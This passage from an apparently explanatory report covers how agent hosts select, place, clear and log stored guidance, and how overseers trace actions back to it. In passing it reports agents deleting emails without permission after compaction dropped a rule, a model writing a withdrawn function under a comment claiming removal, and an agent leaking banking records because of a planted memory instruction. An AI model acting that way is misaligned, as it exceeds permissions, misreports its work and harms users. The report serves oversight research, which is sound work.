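| A reminder at every step | 72.0 | 58.8 | 59.6 | 61.5 |
| The whole memory bank at every step | 74.0 | 52.6 | 57.9 | 58.6 |
| Advice from a model with no memory bank | 62.0 | 54.4 | 66.7 | 60.8 |
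| Ten entries from Mem0, a standard memory product | 68.0 | 59.6 | 58.8 | 60.8 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that choosing when to remind the agent works better than reminding it every time, but their evidence is thin. The version that could withhold reminders completed 170 tasks, while the one that always gave them completed 171. The first version scores higher only if the three areas count equally, which gives the 50 airline tasks more weight. The evidence for selecting what to include is a little stronger, since inserting the whole bank led to 163 completed tasks.

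Some of the improvement probably comes from having a stronger model, Opus 4.6, check a weaker one's work, since its advice was almost as useful without a memory bank. When Opus 4.6 did both jobs, the gain was 2.5 points on τ²-Bench and two extra tasks out of 85 on Terminal-Bench. A weak memory agent can also make results worse. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues used an open model with 27 billion parameters as the memory agent, and the acting agent's average score fell from 0.709 to 0.693. After training for the role, the same model raised it to 0.734.

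Reminders based on recent events also don't cover instructions that should wait for a future event, such as "when the replacement lamp ships, write to the customer". *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) points out this limit in Meta's design and proposes storing these instructions separately, each with the condition that should trigger it.

### Rewriting an item to fit the situation

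The methods so far either deliver a stored item unchanged or leave it out. *MemHarness* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) can also rewrite it. Each memory in the system pairs a piece of advice with a description of the situation it came from. When the agent asks for help, an embedding search returns the three closest memories. The agent's own model then compares the old situations with the present one and writes short, adapted guidance. If nothing applies, the model returns the word EMPTY, and the host tells the agent to rely on its own reasoning.

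In one example from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the agent has to heat a mug. A memory advises it to search the countertops and sink if it can't find a mug in the cabinets or drawers. The agent accepts this advice after opening an empty drawer. When the researchers change the text to put a mug in the drawer, the agent instead rejects the advice by returning EMPTY and picks up the mug.

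MemHarness completed 85.2% of ALFWorld tasks. A model with similar training but no memory completed 76.4%, and one that received its memories unedited completed 70.1%. With its memory switched off for the test, MemHarness still completed 83.0%, so most of the benefit came from training with the memories. Having them available afterwards added only about two points. Rewriting the memories also depends on that training. When an untrained model rewrote them, the success rate was 77.7%, lower than the 83.0% with memory switched off.

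MemHarness is worse at judging whether a memory applies than the mug example suggests. The researchers took 1,000 ALFWorld situations in which a memory applied and had another model edit each situation so that the memory no longer did. MemHarness rejected 0.6% of the memories before the edit and 6.4% after it, and let 37% of the inapplicable ones through unchanged. On WebShop, a simulated online store, it instead rejected most memories whether or not they applied (72% of those that did and 79% of those that didn't).

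Rewriting also makes attribution harder, because the agent no longer receives the text that was stored. In a WebShop example, the stored advice was to check products against the customer's requirements before clicking on one. The rewritten version named a particular pair of shoes and described them as apparently matching the requirements, including memory foam and size. The search results gave only a product code, a name and a price range for those shoes, so rewriting had turned general advice into a specific decision based on invented details. A retrieval log needs to include both versions, because the original advice alone would not show this change.

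### Linking each rule to the moment it was needed

Vahdat and Vaezipoor take a different approach to the same mismatch between what a rule says and when it applies. Their system, forge_dc, learns from corrections that people make during earlier sessions, and records the point at which each correction would have been useful. It works as follows:

1. Software finds the messages in which a user corrected the agent, and groups successive corrections from one person until that person accepts the result. A model also examines the tool calls on their own for repeated failures, or for retries that worked.
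2. A model turns each group into a direct instruction. It labels the instruction as a matter of format or content, and identifies its trigger, the moment in the old session when knowing the rule would have prevented the mistake.
3. Before the agent starts a new task, the host delivers the format rules and any content rules whose triggers resemble the request.
4. Between tool calls, the software searches again, using the request and all the tool calls and results so far. The host adds any newly triggered rules to the next call.

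Searching by trigger compares the current situation with an earlier one rather than with a rule's wording. Format rules need separate treatment because their wording has little to do with the requests they apply to. For example, an instruction to write "USD" next to amounts doesn't resemble a question about a company called Beta Inc.

The system needs the second search to find rules that depend on data from tools. A system that searched only at the start would miss item 4, which becomes relevant when the order lookup returns the lamp's price.

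Vahdat and Vaezipoor tested forge_dc and four simpler systems on 71 scenarios in financial analysis and customer support. In each scenario, the system learned from corrections about one company, and the agent then had to apply them to another. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-4 graded the results against a list of requirements, and a program checked whatever it could.

| System | What it supplied | Average compliance | Tokens added per query |
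|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No guidance | 10% | None |
| doc_naive | Pieces of old transcripts | 55% | 1,705 |
| doc_chunk | Transcript pieces with labels, and correction rates | 63% | 1,063 |
| hybrid_raw | Linked records of corrections, with a lookup after each tool call | 70% | 1,651 |
| lucid_dc | The same, plus rules drawn from tool failures | 82% | 1,641 |
| forge_dc | Direct rules from both sources, delivered by trigger | 95% | 159 |

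The result held up on five other models, with averages between 93% and 97%. Preparing the rules used about 25,000 tokens per scenario, but each later run used 6,250 fewer than doc_naive, so the savings offset the preparation after about four queries. The rules helped even when the original corrections were still in the conversation. On the 54 scenarios where the researchers could test this, the agent complied 69% of the time with the conversation alone and 90% when the rules were added.

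One of the main findings is that agents follow directives more consistently than descriptions of past corrections. This comes from lucid_dc, which put both in the same prompt. The agent reliably followed the directives drawn from tool failures but often ignored users' corrections, which the system had left as raw text. The directives also appeared under a heading that called them mandatory, so their wording alone may not explain the difference. Moving from lucid_dc to forge_dc changed the wording, triggers, conflict handling and timing all at once, and Vahdat and Vaezipoor acknowledge that they can't separate these effects.

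Adding a one-sentence reason to each directive in forge_dc didn't improve results on any model and sometimes made them slightly worse, possibly because a model given a reason can generate objections to it. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* likewise found no significant difference on Claude Code, with 77% compliance when instructions came with a reason and 78% when they didn't. Reasons are still worth storing, especially for past judgments such as item 5. The shop could keep them where the selecting model and the staff can read them, and send the agent only the instruction.

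Vahdat and Vaezipoor built the benchmark, the grading criteria and all five systems themselves, and adapted some of the rival methods used for comparison. Models can also grade too generously. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an earlier experiment with ten instructions per prompt. An AI judge found that 66% of responses followed all ten, but a program found that only 21% did. Vahdat and Vaezipoor's benchmark reduces this risk by including program checks and setting the score to zero if a response fails one. But each scenario began with an empty store, and the largest involved about 100 corrections, so the 95% may not hold for a store with a thousand items written over several years.

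The benchmark also includes cases in which the right response is to change nothing. In one of them, the agent with no guidance was correct every time. Its score fell to 40% with doc_naive and to zero with the next three systems, because they supplied corrections that didn't apply. Only forge_dc left its score unchanged. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* reports a similar drop on a test of unprompted assistance, where Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lower with each of three established memory methods than with no memory. Vahdat and Vaezipoor therefore recommend comparing any such system with an agent that receives no guidance, and including tasks that the guidance isn't meant to affect.

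## Where does the guidance go, and what does clearing it achieve?

Once the host has selected item 2, "Never promise a refund date", it can put the sentence in the system prompt, a message with the user's role, or a tool result. The choice affects how much weight the model gives the sentence, how much a call costs, and how easily the host can remove the sentence later.

### Placement and authority

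Each message in a model's input has a role label, and developers train models to rank instructions by role. This ranking is the instruction hierarchy. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a set of training data for teaching it, uses this order, where ≻ means "takes priority over":

system ≻ developer ≻ user ≻ tool

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, when instructions conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the one with more authority. A company that builds on OpenAI's models, as the shop might, writes the developer messages. In Anthropic's API, such a company uses the system role instead.

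Suppose the customer writes, "Just tell me which day I'll get my money." If item 2 is in the system prompt, it outranks her request, and the agent should decline to name a day. If the host puts item 2 in a user message, Claude treats it as coming from the customer, according to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages*. The two instructions then have equal rank and appear to come from one person, and the request for a date may well be the newer one. If item 2 is in a tool result, it ranks below her request, so the agent should answer her.

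Google Cloud's *Dynamic Prompting* nevertheless recommends putting brief, one-off guidance in tool results. In its example, the tool that verifies a customer's identity also returns her first name and advice to use it. Tool results are a reasonable place for uncontroversial advice like this, but a bad place for a rule that customers will resist.

Text can also have too much authority. Anthropic warns developers not to put tool output or retrieved documents in a system message, because Claude would follow them as the operator's instructions. The same risk applies to any store whose items a model drafts from past conversations. If a customer claimed that a shop always refunds postage, and a model saved this as a lesson, putting that lesson in the system prompt would lead Claude to treat her claim as the shop's rule.

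Models don't follow the hierarchy reliably. In earlier tests reviewed by *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), performance dropped sharply when instructions conflicted, and stating the hierarchy in the prompt helped little. The hierarchy also can't settle a conflict between two items in the same system prompt, because current methods assign authority by the role of the message (*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, 2026). For Claude, Anthropic adds the rule that a later system message overrides an earlier one.

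### How long an item stays in the prompt

The shortest useful lifetime for a piece of guidance is a single model call. footprintjs' *Instructions*, the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, describes a host that rechecks each item's condition before every model call and adds the item's text to that call only if the condition holds. One sample item is a reminder to use the redacted text, and it appears only in the call right after the redaction tool runs.

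Google Cloud describes guidance that lasts for one phase of a conversation. While a customer uses billing support, the prompt lets the agent refund up to $50 without a manager's approval. The host replaces or deletes this rule when the customer moves to another service.

Other guidance lasts for the whole session. In the agents Anthropic hosts for customers, a system message applies to the current turn and every later one, according to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*. Claude Code reads a project's main instruction files when a session starts and holds them in memory. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* page for Claude Code explains that edits to those files have no effect until the user clears or compacts the conversation or restarts the program.

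With one-call lifetimes, the shop's prompts would change like this:

| Call | What has just happened | Items in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer reports the broken lamp, asks when she'll get her money back, and mentions her train | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| 2 | She gives the order number | 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| 3 | The order lookup returns a price of 240 euros | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 4 | She asks to change the delivery address on another order | 6 |
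| 5 | She asks whether the money for the lamp will arrive by Friday | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |

Item 2 drops out in call 4 and comes back in call 5. This works only if the conditions match the cases they are meant for. The footprintjs sample code detects unhappy customers by searching for "upset", "angry" or "frustrated", so it would miss the customer in the documentation's opening example, who is "furious". A search for the word "refund" would also miss a customer who asks for her money back.

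### Why the order of the prompt affects the cost

Rebuilding the prompt can be expensive because of caching. When a call begins with exactly the same text (the prefix) as a recent one, the provider can reuse its earlier processing of that text and charge less for it. If anything in the prefix changes, the provider must reprocess everything after the change. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* page gives the prompt's order as tool definitions, system prompt, then messages, so changing one item in the system prompt means paying to process the whole conversation again.

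For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache and $5 per million tokens processed and stored for five minutes. Suppose the shop's conversation has reached 30,000 tokens, including tool outputs, and the selected guidance takes up 300. The calculation leaves out tool definitions and fixed instructions because they come before both and cost the same either way.

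| Where the new guidance goes | Tokens read from cache | Tokens processed and stored | Cost of the call's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 0 | 30,300 | $0.1515 |
| After the conversation | 30,000 | 300 | $0.0075 |

The early position costs about 20 times as much. If the shop changed its selection in each of 20 calls of this length, it would pay $3.03 instead of $0.15. It might do better to use a fixed list instead of selecting, since reading 10,000 tokens from the cache would add only $0.002 to each call.

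Some systems append guidance at the end for this reason. Claude Code adds a skill's instructions as a new message when someone uses the skill. Anthropic's mid-conversation system messages let operators add rules without changing the prefix, and those rules keep their authority.

Guidance is easy to append but awkward to remove later. Deleting an old message changes the prompt prefix, so the cache can't be reused from that point on. Anthropic therefore advises developers to leave the message in place and append a new one. Anthropic's *Context editing* adds that on some recent Claude models, editing earlier turns can invalidate the model's saved reasoning in every later reply. For accounts opened since August 31, 2026, the API rejects a request that includes invalidated reasoning unless the developer has chosen to drop it. A host can preserve most of the cache by putting guidance after the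 last cached message and leaving it out of the next call, but it may still lose the saved reasoning.

A long pause is a good time to remove old guidance. By default, the cache expires after five minutes without use, so if the customer is silent for an hour on her train, the provider has to reprocess the whole conversation whether or not the old guidance is removed.

### What clearing leaves behind

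Clearing removes an item's text from the prompt. It doesn't remove the agent's earlier replies, plans, file edits or any summary of the conversation, which the agent may have written while the item was in its prompt. In call 4, for example, item 2 is absent, but the agent's earlier statement that it can't give a refund date remains. If that statement leads the agent to avoid dates again, the retrieval log for call 4 won't list item 2 as a possible cause.

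Anthropic's context editing tools can clear old tool results and saved reasoning. When the conversation passes a set length, the API replaces each of the oldest tool results with a placeholder but, by default, keeps the tool calls that requested them. Clearing would delete guidance that arrived in a tool result, perhaps while the agent still needed it, but not guidance that arrived in a system message. Developers can exempt particular tools from clearing, such as one that retrieves policies.

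The alternative to deleting a rule is to tell the model that it no longer applies. Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, tested how well this works. Scripted users asked for Python code along with several empty helper functions, then withdrew the request for one of the helpers. A small model, Qwen3-8B, still wrote the withdrawn function in 1% of cases when the user had asked for two helpers, 24% with five and 40% with eight. It occasionally did so beneath a comment claiming it had removed the function. Two stronger models never wrote the withdrawn function in about 600 cases each.

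Zhu then rebuilt the small model's prompt from only the rules still in force, and the withdrawn function didn't appear in any of 2,968 cases. In a separate comparison, adding a sentence noting the withdrawal reduced the rate from 13.5% to 8.7%, while a rebuilt prompt reduced it to zero. However, 6.0% of the outputs from the rebuilt prompt contained code that the checker couldn't parse, up from 0.2%.

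Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, found a similar difference between cancelling text and deleting it. Shnaidman tested seven small open models on two sets of questions, with a user who repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer and then retracted the claim. Instructions to disregard the earlier claims restored normal behaviour in only two or three of the 14 combinations of model and question set, but deleting the whole exchange did so in all 14. Deleting part of the exchange helped but did not fully restore the model's answers. The test used false claims about facts, and models may treat withdrawn guidance differently.

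Clearing usually removes the item but leaves the agent's own work. Neither experiment covers this situation, because Zhu's scripts contained no earlier replies from the model and Shnaidman's full deletion removed everything.

*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) tested agents in a maze that started with a history of four good or bad steps. In one condition, the host showed the agent only the last six steps, so the initial ones soon dropped out of the prompt. Their quality still affected performance over the next 60 steps, probably because the agent imitated the steps it could still see and so continued the pattern. Another way of trimming the history counteracted the effect.

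Ordinary chats show the same kind of carry-over. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, describe a user who asked for code using a method called UMAP and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. With its earlier reply in the prompt, the model carried over a setting from the UMAP code and introduced a bug. Without that reply, it wrote correct code. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) expresses the problem as an inequality for tasks that a user explains bit by bit:

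p(correct | U_t, A_{t−1}) < p(correct | U_t)

Here U_t is everything the user has written up to turn t, and A_{t−1} is the assistant's earlier replies. On average, including those replies makes a correct answer less likely.

A host can therefore clear more thoroughly by shortening old replies as well. Huang and colleagues replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, and later responses were often as good as or better than those produced with the full history. They were also about 25% shorter, because the models repeated themselves less. For the shop, this would remove the clipped replies that item 6 produced before the train journey, which the agent might otherwise imitate. But the agent would no longer have the exact wording of an earlier reply if it needed it.

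Some traces end up outside the conversation. In *Nothing to See Here* (2026), four models wrote documents that had to leave out a particular item. Traces of the item appeared 15.9 percentage points more often when the user had introduced it and later withdrawn it than when the user had only asked, in the final message, for it to be left out. The extra traces were more often unprompted accounts of what the model had changed. Clearing the prompt doesn't change a document the agent has already sent.

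Few experiments directly test what clearing guidance achieves. A good test would delete an item of guidance, keep the replies the agent wrote with it in the prompt, and compare the agent's next output with its output in a conversation that never included the item. None of these experiments does exactly that.

### Guidance lost while it still applies

The opposite fault is losing a rule the agent still needs, and compaction is a common cause. When a conversation nears the context window limit, the host has a model summarise it and continues from the summary. The summary is meant mainly to keep the task going, so it may leave out a standing rule that is unrelated to the current step.

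*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often agents break a rule after compaction. Each of nine tasks began with a rule, continued with a long stretch of harmless work, and ended with a request that violated the rule, such as a purchase above a $100 limit. Chen ran seven models from different families under seven conditions, for 1,323 episodes in total. No model broke the rule in the 189 episodes where it was still in the prompt. In the 189 episodes with one compaction, the models broke it 30% of the time on average. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and zero for GLM-5.1.

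Agents appear to have broken rules because the summaries left them out. They broke a rule 38% of the time when the summary dropped it, and never when the summary kept it. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of episodes when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's.

Chen also put the same rule in different places before compacting the conversation. Violations didn't increase when the rule was in the system prompt, which the host didn't summarize. They rose by 50 percentage points when it was in a user instruction, 45 in a memory entry and 33 in a tool output. Appending guidance to the conversation to reduce caching costs can therefore make the agent more likely to violate it after compaction.

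Compaction increased violations of organisation-specific rules by 50 points, but violations of general safety norms by only 6. Models often respect those norms, such as not deleting a production database, without instructions. Most of the shop's items are organisation-specific, such as referring refunds above 200 euros to a human, which a model has no reason to do unless someone tells it to.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw the same failure in an email agent. The user asked it to suggest messages to delete but not to act without permission. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, and deleted emails without permission in 30 of the 100 after it. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction. When the researchers restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.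 One summary had changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails, which suggests that restating a rule doesn't always undo what a summary has changed.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found much less harm in long coding runs. After compaction, agents broke a rule in 23 of the 3,940 cases (0.6%) where the latest summary had dropped it, and in 3 of the 1,040 cases (0.3%) where the summary had kept it. In 10 of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs with violations, the agent broke a rule before any compaction, so losing a rule from the summary couldn't explain those early violations.

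The results differ partly because the agents had different tasks to do next. Chen's agents always received a request that would break the rule if they complied, whereas a coding agent can take hundreds of steps without encountering a reason to break a rule. The shop is closer to Chen's case, since customers who want refunds often ask for a date.

The remedy is to keep rules out of the summary and reinsert them afterwards. Chen did this with about 47 tokens of text, and violations fell to zero. The agents also completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in the conversation. Wang and colleagues had a separate program extract the user's constraints and append them to the summary. This preserved over 90% of the constraints, compared with an average of 17% for the compactors they tested.

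A host that selects items from a store before each call already has this protection, because the wording of item 2 never depends on a summary. But the host must still detect from the summary that the conversation is about a refund.

Compaction can also make temporary guidance permanent. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) notes that a summary can change the meaning or status of the information it keeps. Suppose the host compacts the shop's conversation while item 4 is in the prompt, and the summary states as a fact that the lamp refund needs a human. If staff then corrected the limit in item 4 to 500 euros, the agent might still hand the customer over because of the summary.

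## What can a recorded run show about which guidance was used?

To find out whether the shop's agent used item 4, an overseer first needs to know what text the agent received and when. A log that lists only "item 4" isn't enough, because staff may since have raised the limit from 200 to 500 euros, and some systems shorten or rewrite an item before it reaches the prompt. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found little work on tracing an action back to the stored records behind it. If the system didn't keep a history of those records, an auditor can only inspect their current values.

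### A record of one delivery

In the five-call conversation described earlier, item 4 first reached the agent in call 3, after the order lookup returned a price of 240 euros. A minimum record of that delivery would be:

| Field | Entry | Why an overseer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Item and version | Item 4, version 1 | Staff may edit the item later |
| Exact text | "Refunds above 200 euros go to a human." | The host may have changed the stored wording |
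| Position | System prompt, third of five items | Position affects the item's authority |
| First call that included it | Call 3 | The item can't explain anything the agent did earlier |
| First call without it | Call 4 | From here on, the item can only act through what the agent has already written |

Item 4 returns in call 5 and needs a second record. By then the agent may already have told the customer that a colleague will handle her refund, so the new copy may add nothing.

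Existing tools supply most of these fields. agentfootprint's *Context engineering recorder*, in the footprintjs documentation, describes an event that the software emits whenever text enters the prompt, giving the item's identifier, its position and the reason for including it. The examples print only a summary of the text, though, so an operator would also need to save the full input. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* page, part of an open standard for recording what software does, defines fields for the system instructions, the messages in order, and the identifier and relevance score of each retrieved document. It has no field for an item's version or for the call at which the item left the prompt. An overseer can identify that call by comparing successive inputs, but only if the operator saved them in full, and the standard allows tools to truncate them.

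The host's conversation history can also be incomplete, because some hosts add guidance to the request they send to the model without saving it in the history. Xu and colleagues therefore record each request at the model's API and check that they can find every delivered text in it.

### How MemUse judges a delivery

With a record like this, a person or another model can look for signs that the agent used an item. MemUse, the method that Xu and colleagues published in November 2026, has a language model do this from the recorded run alone, without running the agent again:

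1. Identify each delivery, which can contain several stored entries. The software notes whether each entry arrived whole or cut short, and the judge receives only the text that the agent received.
2. Reconstruct what the agent could already see, which is everything else in that input.
3. Group repeated deliveries. If the host keeps inserting the same entries while an earlier copy is still visible, the judge assesses them once.
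4. Set a credit window for each entry, which is the range of steps whose actions the judge may credit to it.
5. Rate each entry on five questions.
6. Check by program that the judge read the evidence its ratings depend on.

Grouping reduced the study's 109,059 deliveries to 20,703 groups, of which 15,271 needed a judge. Most of the other groups were searches that returned nothing or copies that only repeated text the agent could still see.

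The credit window for item 4 would open at call 3 and close after call 4, because call 5 contains a new copy. Call 4 is included even though its prompt doesn't contain item 4, because the agent can still act on guidance it read earlier. The judge also follows the consequences of an action after the window closes. If the agent booked a handover in call 3 and a colleague had rejected it by call 5, the rejection would count as a result of the first delivery. Extending the window past the call that delivered the guidance mattered. Of the entries that agents acted on, about 52% first shaped an action after the call that delivered them, and 11% did so at least five steps later.

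The judge then answers these questions about each entry:

| Rating | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does the text apply to the task or to what the agent is trying to do at that moment? | Yes or no |
| Accuracy | Does the evidence support the entry's claim? | Supported, contradicted, or neither |
| Novelty | Does the entry add to what the agent could already see? | New, settles an open question, redundant, or undetermined |
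| Influence | What did the entry demonstrably shape? | An action, the choice to open a fuller version, a mention, nothing established, or undetermined |
| Effect | Did the resulting actions help? | Improved, no effect, harmed, or undetermined |

The influence rating depends on what the agent had written before it received the entry. Xu and colleagues give the judge an example in which an entry recommends adding a delay between retries of a failed request. The agent receives the entry at step 6 and adds the delay at step 7 without mentioning the entry. If the agent had already planned the delay at step 4, the judge should conclude that the entry had no influence. If the agent had only wondered at step 4 whether the retries needed a delay, the influence is undetermined. If it had only printed the code at step 4, the judge should conclude that the agent acted on the entry.

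These rules work less well for some of the shop's items than for programming tips. The judge may not credit an entry when the mistake it warns against never happens. Item 2 could therefore keep the agent from promising refund dates in a hundred conversations and never be rated helpful. Routine advice has a similar problem, because the judge credits it only if the agent used a detail found nowhere else. Many agents would ask for an order number anyway, so item 1 might get little credit.

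The program checks how much of the run the judge has read. To report that an entry influenced nothing, the judge must have read every step in the credit window in full, not just in search excerpts. To rate an effect, it must read to the end of the run. The program sent back 949 of the 15,271 assessments, mostly because of incomplete reading. Of the 809 returned assessments whose first answer the program could parse, only 17 changed a rating afterwards, so the extra reading made little difference to the results.

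Even a judge that reads everything can be wrong, and Xu and colleagues have not measured how often theirs agrees with people. They gave it the accepted fix for each programming task, which should have helped it assess relevance and accuracy, but a shop would have no such reference answer for most conversations.

### What the judge found in 8,000 runs

Xu and colleagues applied MemUse to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. The agent ran on GPT-6 Luna, a small model, and attempted each task four times with each of four memory set-ups and four times without memory. MemGovern lets the agent search a fixed collection of cards about past software fixes. Mem0, tested in two configurations, inserts memories from earlier tasks when a new task starts and also lets the agent search for more. TencentDB Agent Memory inserts general working principles and lists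 of available skills into every call, and the agent can open the full versions.

| | MemGovern | Mem0 (two configurations) | TencentDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in success rate, in points | +0.40 | −0.20 and −0.25 | −0.30 |
| Increase in cost per task | 9% | 38% in both | 293% |
| Relevant share of an average delivery | 15% | 1.4% in both | 28% |
| Relevant entries that went unused | 51% | 77% and 80% | 75% |
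| Helpful entries per million tokens delivered | 50.5 | 4.9 and 4.1 | 3.1 |

The success rates are almost no help in judging these systems. All of them were within 0.4 points of the 73.0% average without memory, a much smaller difference than the spread among the four runs without memory, which ranged from 71.8% to 75.0%. The judge's ratings differ much more. TencentDB has the highest share of relevant text, but much of that comes from its block of general principles, and such advice can be relevant to every task without giving an agent anything specific to do. The judge rated this block relevant in all 1,996 runs that included it, but found that the agent acted on it in only nine.

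Most delivered text was irrelevant, and the agent ignored much of the relevant text. Repetition explains only part of this, because between 48% and 90% of the unused relevant entries, depending on the set-up, contained something the agent couldn't already see. Full texts were far more useful than lists and previews. In TencentDB, fully opened skills made up 2% of the delivered tokens but 86% of the helpful entries. Previews still helped by leading the agent to the full text.

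Of the 714 entries that agents acted on, the judge rated 421 as helpful, 16 as harmful and 64 as having no effect. It couldn't determine the effect of the other 213, so the true ratio of helpful to harmful entries is uncertain.

Agents failed in 23.2% of the runs with helpful use and succeeded in 5 of the 16 runs with harmful use. In one successful run, a skill written for a different bug led the agent to the wrong part of a program. The agent reproduced the problem, realised that this part wasn't responsible, and fixed the right file. In a failed run, a card helped the agent repair one of two related errors, but the agent left the second in place, although the card's advice was to repair both.

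An operator who compares only outcomes could also credit guidance for results it did little to cause. In 71 runs, an agent with memory solved a task that all four runs without memory had failed, but the judge found helpful use in only six of these. In another 87 runs, the agent failed a task that all four runs without memory had solved, and the judge found harmful use in one. Most of these differences look like ordinary variation between runs.

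An entry's accuracy was also a poor predictor of its effect. Ten entries helped even though the evidence contradicted them, for instance because testing a mistaken fix exposed the real cause. The evidence contradicted only three of the 16 harmful entries. Some of the others were irrelevant to the task, but the agent followed them anyway.

Some of MemGovern's cards came from discussions of the same problems it was tested on, which further weakens its results. Three of these cards accounted for 7 of its 84 helpful entries. Xu and colleagues didn't check the whole collection, so the overlap may be larger.

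Stored guidance does sometimes improve success rates. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex written procedures based on earlier runs. Without them, Codex succeeded on 59% of a set of command-line tasks. Its success rate rose to 75% with procedures drawn from five successful runs, and fell to 52% with procedures drawn from five failed runs.

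### Simpler checks for use

MemUse needed about five model calls for each group of deliveries it judged. It takes less computation to check whether a distinctive value from the guidance appears in the agent's actions. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested agents on tasks that depended on facts from earlier sessions, such as a refund amount that a customer and the shop had agreed on. They made sure the agent could find the value only in memory, so seeing it in a tool call was strong evidence that the agent had used the memory.

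In one set of tasks, the search returned the correct value 55 times, and the agent, running on GPT-4.1 mini, used it in 30 of those cases. The program slightly undercounts use. A person who labelled 100 cases agreed with the program on 93. In the other seven, the person thought the agent had used the value and the program had missed it, usually because the agent had changed the value's format.

Searching the agent's output for a value from the rule would suit a rule with an unusual number or code in it. It wouldn't work for "keep replies short", which contains no such value. A limit such as 200 euros is also hard to check this way, since the agent can obey it without writing the number.

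Logs can also show which guidance files an agent opened, but opening a file doesn't prove that the agent followed it. Jiang and colleagues gave agents between 5 and 100 skills, including the ones annotators had marked as right for the task. As the collection grew, the right skills' share of those opened fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, because the agents opened many others too. Their success rate changed little, from 36.4% to 39.3%. Some of the other skills may have helped, and the agents may have solved some tasks without any skill.

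### An action can match guidance by coincidence

Even with a complete record, a careful judge can't settle whether an entry changed the agent's output. In the example of the retry delay, the judge credits the entry, although Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a capable agent could have thought of the delay by itself. The judge can also miss an influence, because an entry may affect the agent without leaving a trace. A finding of no influence therefore means only that the record doesn't establish any. Settling either case requires running the agent again without the entry.

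Research on failed runs suggests that readers of a transcript are often wrong about causes. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, asked four models to mark the first mistake in each of 47 failed programming runs. The researchers then restarted the agent from points along each run, about 331 times per run, to measure how its chance of success changed from step to step.

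If a model correctly identifies the step that ruined a run, the agent's chance of success should drop at that step. It didn't drop at 66% of the steps that models marked, and models picked the step with the largest drop in only 7 of 188 answers. A human annotator did somewhat better, but the chance of success also didn't drop at five of the ten human-marked steps that the researchers tested. The estimates rest on as few as 16 restarts on each side of a step, so they could miss a small drop.

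MemUse's judge may be more reliable than this, because judging whether an action follows a particular piece of advice is easier than picking one decisive step out of sixty. But it too reads a run in hindsight and must infer a cause from the text alone.

### Tracing an action back to its source

MemUse starts with an item and looks for its effects, but an overseer investigating a bad reply needs to work from the reply back to its cause. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this at Huawei, described in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*. It contains 1,351 trajectories, or recorded runs, from existing tests of agents' usefulness and security. Labels on each run mark the behaviour to explain and the one earlier component that was its main cause. A component can be a system instruction, a user message, a stored memory, or a tool call with its result. In one run, the agent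 disclosed banking records after several tool calls, and the label identifies an instruction in the agent's persistent memory as the cause.

An attribution method has to rank the earlier components by how much they contributed. Chen and colleagues tested two simple methods, both of which use the probability that a model assigns to the behaviour. The first adds the components one at a time, in their original order, and scores each by how much it raises that probability:

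score(cᵢ) = log p(y | c₁, …, cᵢ) − log p(y | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

Here y is the behaviour and c₁ to cᵢ are the components up to position i. The second method removes one component at a time from the full run and measures how far the probability of y falls. The table gives the share of runs in which each method ranked the labelled cause first.

| Behaviour | Runs tested | Adding components in order | Leaving one out |
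|---|---|---|---|
| Doing what the user asked | 409 | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe action | 531 | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Refusing an unsafe request | 409 | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All | 1,349 | 36.9% | 53.7% |

Neither method is reliable enough to use alone, and the better choice depends on the behaviour. Leaving one component out identified the cause of an unsafe action 85.2% of the time when the cause came immediately before the action, but only 36.8% of the time when other components came in between. Item 4 can easily be several tool calls away from the decision it affects, so it is one of the harder cases.

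Some apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. Models helped write and review the labels, and Chen and colleagues accept that some runs have more than one plausible explanation. The benchmark also treats a whole message as a single component. If the shop's six items were all in one system prompt, a method could get a perfect score by identifying the system prompt as the cause, without showing which item was responsible.

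Future methods could also score well for the wrong reasons. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined a similar benchmark in which each run contained one planted error. In one agent's runs, the written reasoning stopped right after the planted error, so a program could find the error 99.7% of the time without reading any of the text. Models trained on those labels scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. Many of the unsafe actions in Chen and colleagues' benchmark come from planted attacks, so a method that scores well on them would need a similar test before an overseer relied on it for ordinary guidance.

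## Would the output have been different without the item?

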